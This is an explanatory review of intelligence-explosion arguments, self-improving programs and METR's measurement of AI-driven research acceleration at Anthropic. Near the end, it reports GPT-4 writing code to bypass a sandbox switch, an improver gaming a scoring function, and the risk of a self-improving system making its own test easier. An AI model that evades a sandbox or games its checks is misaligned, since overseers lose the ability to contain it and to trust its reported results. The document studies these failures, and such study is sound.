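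Ord gives more attention to how long each round of improvement takes. Reaching infinity by a fixed date would take infinitely many rounds, so their length would have to shrink toward zero. This is mathematically possible. In Solomonoff's example, computer speed doubles in two years, the faster machines achieve the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. But real rounds include training, testing and sometimes building hardware. If rounds have any minimum length, progress can't reach infinity by a fixed date, no matter how large the gain from each round.

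In the worked example, every doubling after the twentieth would have to take three months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that training a leading model can already take three months or more. A laboratory could work around this limit for a while by upgrading a finished model between training runs, though it is unclear how much progress that would allow. Ord guesses that growth would speed up while the rounds were getting shorter, then continue exponentially at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off.

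He also points out that A measures efficiency, so the model describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of automated researchers keeps growing, rather than an intelligence explosion, in which they get cleverer.

### What the returns to research have been

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If software improved at a steady rate while the research workforce grew, the growth in labor must have just offset the growing difficulty. Then λ/β equals the number of times A doubled for each doubling of L. Researchers call this ratio the returns to research, or r, and the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

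*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, exactly at the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts r at 1.07 and compares this with earlier figures from Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil and colleagues (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

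| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency of AI models, staff growth |
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |

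Most of the central estimates of r are a little above 1, but almost every range includes 1, so we can't tell from the data whether the loop would accelerate or fade. Much of the uncertainty comes from measuring efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency gains from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process. If the workforce triples every year, r would be about 0.4 using the lower figure and about 2.1 using the higher one.

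Another reason for caution is that the laboratories' stock of chips grew about as fast as their staff. If the chips contributed to the progress, adding labor alone would achieve less than these figures suggest.

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about the size of r. Using Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears. Most of the older dispute was about those two assumptions.

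### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that the central unknown is the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking a mind gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years under slow, blind selection, and the gains in ability don't seem to have shrunk. He inferred that a deliberate designer could expect good returns too.

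That inference is weak because natural selection enlarged an existing design in a single lineage, which is a poor guide to how much research it takes to find a better algorithm. Yudkowsky himself presented the returns as an open question that needed more study.

The economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson held that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which thousands of organizations make and then copy or buy from one another. A single project that improved its own tools would therefore not outrun everybody else. He gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and early hypertext but didn't take over the computer industry. Hanson accepted that growth could accelerate, and thought an economy with machine workers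 might double in a month or less, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together.

Hanson has been right that AI improves in small steps. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in software efficiency to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs. The leading AI systems have also come from large companies with rivals close behind, not from one isolated program. But progress through small steps can still be fast. The growth model has no term for the size of an innovation, and automated researchers that can run thousands of trials, each using little compute, may be especially good at finding small ones. So Hanson's argument is better evidence about whether one project would pull far ahead than about whether λ is greater than β.

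### Chollet's case against an explosion

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a mind's achievements depend on its body, its surroundings and the civilization it grows up in, so a better brain alone would soon run into limits elsewhere. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist. Science, for example, produces knowledge and instruments that help scientists produce more, but he said its progress has been roughly linear while the number of scientists grew exponentially.

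Yudkowsky replied within weeks that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that such systems can't grow exponentially. The graph is a fair answer to the general claim but a weaker answer to the claim about AI, because the world's population also grew.

A better reply is that whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate. Each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is linear in points and exponential in odds, and neither description is more correct than the other.

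The same ambiguity affects AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Each additional point has taken roughly the same percentage increase in computing power or software efficiency, so exponential growth in inputs has produced linear gains, much as Chollet said. But linear gains can still lead to accelerating self-improvement if each point raises research productivity by a large enough percentage, which Cunningham and colleagues put at about 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since early 2025 is 9%, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which are probably too high. They also think the figure has been rising.

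Chollet's argument about surroundings is now weaker for AI research than for other work, because automated researchers have tools, libraries and thousands of copies of themselves to work with, and can test most ideas on a computer. The argument still applies in fields such as biology, where Chan and colleagues expect progress to depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

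### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic case against sustained acceleration in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that such a dramatic claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters had offered. He also gave reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, some part of the process becomes a bottleneck, physical resources run out, and large increases in computing power produce only modest gains in performance. This last objection has the same problem of scale as Chollet's.

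The evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong, but it supports less than it seems to. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the steady doubling in the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over the same four decades, however, density doubled about twenty times, while the research workforce doubled only about four times. By the measure above, r was about 5. Ideas got much harder to find, and the returns were still far above the threshold. (Chips didn't run away because people, not chips, were doing the research, and because each generation needed new factories.)

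Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth are better supported. Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that continually accelerating growth is a strong assumption, and the estimates of r don't show that it would stay above 1 for long. But a few years of acceleration is a much weaker claim, and would be enough to cause the upheaval that Chan and colleagues worry about. Whether even that is possible depends largely on whether Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks holds.

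### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a loop that runs on software alone, the number of automated researchers grows while the stock of chips stays the same, so each researcher can run fewer experiments. Careful thought might make up for this, because a good researcher can skip the experiments that aren't worth running, but the extra researchers might also just end up waiting for chips.

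Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much depends on it:

- If the elasticity is above 1, labor can replace experiments and the condition is still that λ is greater than β.
- If it is exactly 1, only labor's share of research spending counts. With a share of one half, the λ of 0.6 in the worked example shrinks to 0.3. That is below β, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.
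- If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips caps the research effort. Growth could then accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because in that case human researchers could have started an explosion without any help from AI.

The estimate of the elasticity uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. For every 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, computing per employee rose by about 26%. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labor and computing power look like good substitutes.

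But the largest models also grew enormously over the same period. If an experiment is informative only when it is nearly as large as the best current model, useful experiments became more expensive, not cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor and experiments work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and trucks.

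Neither answer deserves much confidence. If the first version were right, adjusting for model size shouldn't have changed the result, but the adjustment reversed it. The second version depends on how much computing power companies use for research, which they don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of what the companies used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs in the comparison. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The dataset has only 27 entries, each covering one company in one year. In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call the question the empirical crux of the debate and don't treat the study as having settled it.

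Later work has added arguments on both sides but has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that automated researchers might find better ways to do so, which would reduce the computing power experiments need. But Cunningham and colleagues discuss a 2025 finding by Hans Gundlach and others that much past progress in algorithms helps mainly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would stop helping once the supply of chips stopped growing. Researchers may, however, have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because they expected such runs, and might find other kinds if they had to.

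An experiment could answer this question better than more arguments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to use AI agents as the labor, and cheapest to ask research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

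### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

The basic model also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which is how much work AI does per chip on tasks it can already handle, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can handle at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If capability stalls, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. As capability grows, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so efficiency has to grow too.

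Capability looks like a smaller problem than efficiency in his estimates. According to measurements he uses from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He infers from the distribution of METR's task lengths that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, compared with 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table.

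Tadepalli then varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He cautions that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it omits the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. I also expect his capability figure is too high, since choosing a research direction is probably not just a longer version of the tasks that METR sets.

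Uneven progress could also produce a short burst of faster growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half the computing power, perfecting one can at most double the efficiency of the whole system. Growth may accelerate while AI improves that part, then stall until it learns to improve the other.

### Delays and losses

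Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts these frictions into a single threshold, much like the critical size of Turing's atomic pile. He defines a reproduction number:

R = (gain × share that survives) ÷ hardening.

The gain is how strongly a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing went wrong. Only a share of this gain survives testing, training and deployment in the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if R is below 1, the effect dies away.

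In the basic model, more money, staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress is not by itself a sign that the threshold is near. Delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast an extra gain can grow. However much research a laboratory does, the gain can't grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle.

In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R starts at 0.75 because half of the potential gain is lost. It briefly rises slightly above 1 as the losses shrink, then falls again as progress gets harder. Without any feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach a point that stands for human-level AI and another 72 to reach one that stands for superintelligence. In this scenario, it takes about 13 and 12 years. In another scenario, where R never reaches 1, the second interval still falls to 53 years. Burtsev chose the numbers for illustration, and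 nobody has yet separately measured the gain, the losses or how much harder progress gets, so these times aren't forecasts.

His model also allows improvements to spread between laboratories. Suppose that in each cycle, two rival laboratories each keep 0.7 of the effect of their own last improvement and pick up 0.5 from the other. Each alone would have an R of 0.7, which is below the threshold, but together they have an R of 1.2. The industry as a whole can therefore accelerate even when innovation is scattered, which Hanson gave as a reason why no single project would pull far ahead.

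## Programs built to rewrite themselves

The estimates of returns to research come from fields where people did the research. Building a program that changes itself is a more direct way to test whether self-improvement compounds. Researchers have tried this since the 1970s. None of their programs has achieved runaway self-improvement, though recent ones get much further than the early ones.

### AM and Eurisko

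The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM in the mid-1970s to make discoveries in mathematics. It started with elementary ideas about sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM used some rules to propose new concepts by altering old ones, some to suggest experiments, and others to rate how interesting the results were. It added concepts that rated well to its vocabulary and could then apply the rules to them. In this way AM got from sets to numbers and then to primes.

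Then AM stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's heuristics, which stayed the same while the subject changed. AM had reached number theory but couldn't discover powerful new heuristics suited to it. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too, and Lenat spent about six years on a successor, Eurisko, that did so.

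Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that stored its heuristics in the same format as its concepts, as records with dozens of named fields. A heuristic for modifying concepts could therefore modify heuristics too. Eurisko repeatedly picked a topic, chose the most promising task, ran the relevant heuristics and recorded the results. Each record included a number rating its worth, which rose or fell with experience.

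Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into design rules, which guided the next alterations. It ended up with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. This fleet won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. One general rule from the first year, to choose designs that are nearly but not quite extreme, helped it find the second fleet quickly, which is a small but real case of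 an improvement making later improvements easier.

Lenat credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. Every morning he went through the results, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He described the discoveries as loopholes rather than insights into naval design. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101.

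In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts over 500 hours. Two hundred proved interesting, and eleven of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat had also stored the program's main control loop in editable form so Eurisko could rewrite it. He reported that this "has always resulted in bugs", because the program didn't know enough about programming. Eurisko could improve its rules but not the code that ran them, which a seed AI would also have to improve.

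Lenat attributed the difficulty to notation. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a useful concept often gives another useful one. For example, giving the multiplication code the same number twice produces squaring. Heuristics written in Lisp were long, and the same kinds of change almost always ruined them. Eurisko divided each heuristic into many fields, so that small changes usually produced sensible rules again. But people had done much of the work of designing this notation, and Eurisko could do only a little of it itself. A program of this kind is therefore likely to stall whenever it reaches a subject for which nobody has supplied a good notation. Haase (1987) similarly concluded in *Discovery Systems* that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of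 its representations and their meaning.

The evidence from Eurisko is also thin. The 2009 forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* quotes Yudkowsky's description of the program as perhaps "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built", but says that Lenat had never released the code and that nobody had reproduced his results.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models have eased Eurisko's main difficulty. A model trained on an enormous amount of human-written code usually produces sensible changes, in whatever notation the program uses. Recent systems therefore leave the model unchanged and use it to rewrite the surrounding code, called the scaffold. The scaffold controls which prompts the model receives, how often it receives them, and how its answers are used.

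In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way to score it, the improver prompts GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each candidate by how well it improved solutions to a sample task. The highest-scoring candidate became the new improver, which they ran on its own code in turn, and so on.

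The sample task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string had a label showing whether a hidden selection of its bits contained an odd number of ones, but some labels were wrong. The solver had to label new strings correctly, and random guessing would get 50%. With GPT-4, the original improver reached about 61%, and the average over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 came up with several standard search methods for its scaffold, including some that researchers first applied to language models after GPT-4's training data ended.

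The gains carried over to other tasks. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, taken after four rounds, on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all five, though by very different amounts. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model, the same loop lowered the average score from round to round, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. This looks like the threshold in the growth models, with the quality of the underlying model determining whether scores rise or fall. The loop can't raise that quality because it never changes the model, which is why Zelikman and colleagues don't call it full recursive self-improvement. The process also takes a lot of computation. Testing one candidate means running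 it on several copies of the task, with many calls to the model each time, so the computation needed for the search grows much faster than the computation needed to use the finished improver.

It is less clear whether the improvers got better at improving themselves. The score measured how well they improved solutions to the puzzle, and the researchers note that an improver can get better at that without getting better at improving its own code.

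### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and added a form of natural selection. Their system works on coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. It goes through the following steps:

1. An archive begins with one simple agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that can run commands and edit files.
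2. The system picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chances and many existing offspring lower them, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at the test, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a test of ten programming tasks. If it passes, it gets another 50, and the best agents get 200.
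5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive.

The agent can change anything in its own code, including its prompts, tools and working methods, but not the language model, the test, or the rules for running the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents made ordinary engineering improvements, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, and trying a task several times and having a model choose the best attempt. Each SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees.

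Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with a part removed, which helps show how much of the gain came from self-improvement. The Polyglot figures here are for a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
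| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made all the changes, the process wasn't recursive, because the editor never improved. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on the Polyglot sample, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. So more than half of the progress came from plain search, and recursion can explain at most the rest. There is more direct evidence that the editors improved, since 51% of the new agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did all the editing. Gains also tapered off quickly when the editor was fixed.

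Whether the gains carry over to other models depends on the test. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot was only about one percentage point better than the starting agent when either of two Claude models replaced OpenAI's o3-mini, the model used in its tests. On Polyglot, switching to a better model helped more than rewriting the scaffold. The starting agent solved 35.6% of Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 30.7% after 80 rounds of self-modification with o3-mini.

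Nobody knows where the full system would have leveled off, because the researchers stopped at 80 rounds. Its best SWE-bench agent roughly matched the best open-source agent designed by hand and fell short of the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues expect the underlying model to set the limit. They suggest letting the system rewrite its own training code, but left that for later because training a model is expensive.

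### Improving the improver

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit the human-written part of the system that turns an agent's failures into an instruction for the next change. The design also depends on coding being both the skill tested and the skill needed for self-modification. An agent that got better at reviewing papers would not get better at rewriting itself as a result.

Jenny Zhang, who co-led the 2025 work, tried to close this gap with another group in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which puts two agents into one editable program. One agent does the task. The other receives the code, the past results and the number of rounds left, and may rewrite any of the code, including its own. The archive works as before, and the language model, the test and the method for choosing parents stay fixed.

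The new system did no better than the old one at coding, where its score on the full Polyglot test rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. It was much more useful on other tasks. After 100 rounds, its best agents matched conferences' decisions to accept or reject a paper 71% of the time. The old system scored zero on this task. When people rewrote its instructions for the task, it scored 59%, which was not statistically different from 71%. The new system's starting agent also scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format.

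The most interesting experiment directly tested the ability to improve. The researchers took rewriting agents that had developed on paper review and robot control, and had them produce graders for mathematical olympiad solutions, a task they had never seen. This time, the agents could not change themselves. In 50 rounds, they produced graders that agreed with human experts 63% of the time, while the original rewriting agent typically made no progress. Moving only the rewriting part to the new task gave 62%, while moving only the part that did the old tasks gave 10%. The agents had added a memory of past attempts and a way of tracking which changes had helped, and these were also useful on the new task.

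This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs, but weaker evidence that the improvements compound. After 200 rounds of rewriting themselves on the grading task, the experienced agents reached 64% and the original one 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. So experience gave the agents a head start but didn't clearly raise their final score. The system also made only a small gain when it started from a strong grader designed by people, raising its accuracy on the full set of grading problems from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

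Other successors focus on how changes are chosen and what information they draw on. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a perfect measure of this kind would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine, under reasonable assumptions. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can compare its records on several tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task, before it changes itself.

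### AlphaEvolve and the model underneath

None of these systems changes its language model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, doesn't either, but its discoveries have helped to train later models. An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version. It stores the best versions in a database and draws on them for the next proposals.

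One of the programs was a kernel, a small routine that multiplies matrices when Google trains Gemini. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Chen and colleagues call AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development.

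The feedback was real but weak. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a saving of 1% is worth about three days of ordinary progress. The two figures for the kernel imply that it used only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. Continued gains require a steady supply of new parts to speed up. Engineers have since used the same method on other production software, and Chen and colleagues list systems that search for new algorithms for training language models, where the possible gains are larger. With AlphaEvolve, people still chose the targets, wrote the scoring programs and trained the next model.

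### What stands in for human judgment

All of these programs needed a way to identify which changes were improvements. Eurisko relied on simulated battles and Lenat's morning review, and the later systems used an automatic test. Chen and colleagues found this pattern throughout the papers they surveyed, and they describe every improvement loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment".

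They sort the work by what the system improves. The largest group, with 393 papers, covers systems that improve while in use, for example by rewriting their scaffold, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. Another 340 papers cover models that learn from training data or rewards they generate themselves, 318 cover improving the evaluator, and 139, including the work on AlphaEvolve, cover automating research. The other 60 deal with theory and safety. A second scale covers human involvement, which ranges from reviewing every change, to only auditing the results of an automatic test, to taking no part. Nearly all of the work still involves people and improves a system against a fixed outside standard.

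Chen and colleagues also rank the signals by reliability. Formal proof checkers come first, because they never accept a false proof, followed by running and testing the code, another model's verdict, and a model's confidence in its own answer. Self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is most reliable, though Chen and colleagues present this as a pattern they noticed, not a measured law. One experiment they cite fits the pattern. Models from three providers criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information, and the amount of new content per round fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted the process.

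Lenat partly foresaw this. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, from the same series as his Eurisko paper, he pointed out that a discovery program can work only in fields where it can observe results for itself, and he named mathematics, programming and games as the best ones. Forty years later, most of the successes are still in those fields.

Even a good test can give misleading results, because the program searches for anything that raises its score. Zelikman and colleagues once measured an "accuracy" of over 1,000% because an improver returned its answers in a shape that their scoring code miscounted. When they added a switch that confined the program to a safe environment, GPT-4 wrote code to get around it in 0.42% of 10,000 attempts, and a written warning didn't reduce the rate. Eurisko's 101-person crews came from the same kind of search. That trick was clever in a war game, but in a program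 meant to become more intelligent, a similar trick would be a false improvement that later versions inherit.

A fixed test eventually becomes too easy or stops measuring what matters, so a true seed AI might need to be able to rewrite its test as well. But the quickest way for it to raise its score would then be to make the test easier. Some recent systems try to manage this risk by letting agents and their evaluators develop together. Chen and colleagues also describe an autonomous system that spent several weeks improving a language model of 30 billion parameters. The system detected that its own measure of progress was reaching record highs while an outside score stayed flat, and it began to treat high marks on its own measure as a warning sign. It could detect the problem only because it had an outside score, chosen by people, for comparison.

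## AI systems that do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the code around its language model but leaves the model itself unchanged. AI companies replace the model every few months, and the old model now writes much of the code that trains the new one. This loop involves the whole company, which also hires people, buys chips and learns from its rivals. Any of these can speed up progress, so it is hard to tell how much of a speed-up comes from the AI.

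### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, but didn't try out the unreleased models themselves.

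Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear specification. The team wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from the redactions that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

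Anthropic's public risk report in August had been more cautious, stating that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly caused by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic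 wrote in early November, in its filing for a stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

### How to measure the pace of a laboratory

The main public evidence is a graph of test scores over time. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which also covers models it never released. The natural choice of date for an unreleased model is the day most employees could start using it.

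METR then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they have risen 1.9 times as fast since that month (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Even the bottom of that interval is well above 1, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale. Whether the step from 60 to 70 is as large as the step from 70 to 80 depends on the index's assumptions about how hard and easy tasks are distributed. A scale that stretches the top end makes steady progress look like acceleration, the same ambiguity that Ord found in chess ratings. When METR varied such assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

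The choice of baseline could also mislead. If Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025, a return to normal would look like a speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation would mean that 1.9 overstates the speed-up. The second would make comparisons between companies unreliable, so 1.4 isn't necessarily more accurate.

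A single unusually good model could also steepen the trend line. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could show one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The newer internal models make this less plausible, because they raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 instead of lowering it. This is probably the best public evidence that the change has lasted.

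Even if the change lasts, automation may not be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models first appeared in 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further speed-up after October 2025. But they are an example of how one new training method can speed up progress across the industry without AI having done the research.

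### How much of the speed-up is AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers considered the most obvious alternative explanation for the speed-up, faster growth in the computing power used to train models, and were confident that it was not the cause. They thought that factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 they credited AI with most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance.

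The 80% matters more for self-improvement than the 1.9 does, because a laboratory that speeds up by hiring isn't improving itself through its AI. The 80% is also less well supported. METR called it a substantially uncertain judgment, Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and readers can't see some of the evidence behind it. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas, but another named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

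Cotra argues that if AI did cause the doubling, it must be speeding up researchers much more than twofold. Suppose that computing power and better software used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each per year. To double the total to four units while computing power still adds one, software has to add three. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it without more experiments takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a speedup of four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

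Staff at Anthropic gave a similar number in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This agreement is weak support, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's answer depends heavily on the assumption that labor can partly replace experiments. If labor and experiments work only in fixed proportions, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggested, then even a thousandfold increase in labor would not have doubled progress. Conversely, if METR is right about the cause, and the supply of chips for experiments grew no faster than before, then labor can replace experiments to a useful degree, and experiments limit progress less than that pessimistic estimate implied.

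### Lines of code, staff polls and timed tests

Companies can measure code output more easily than research progress. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

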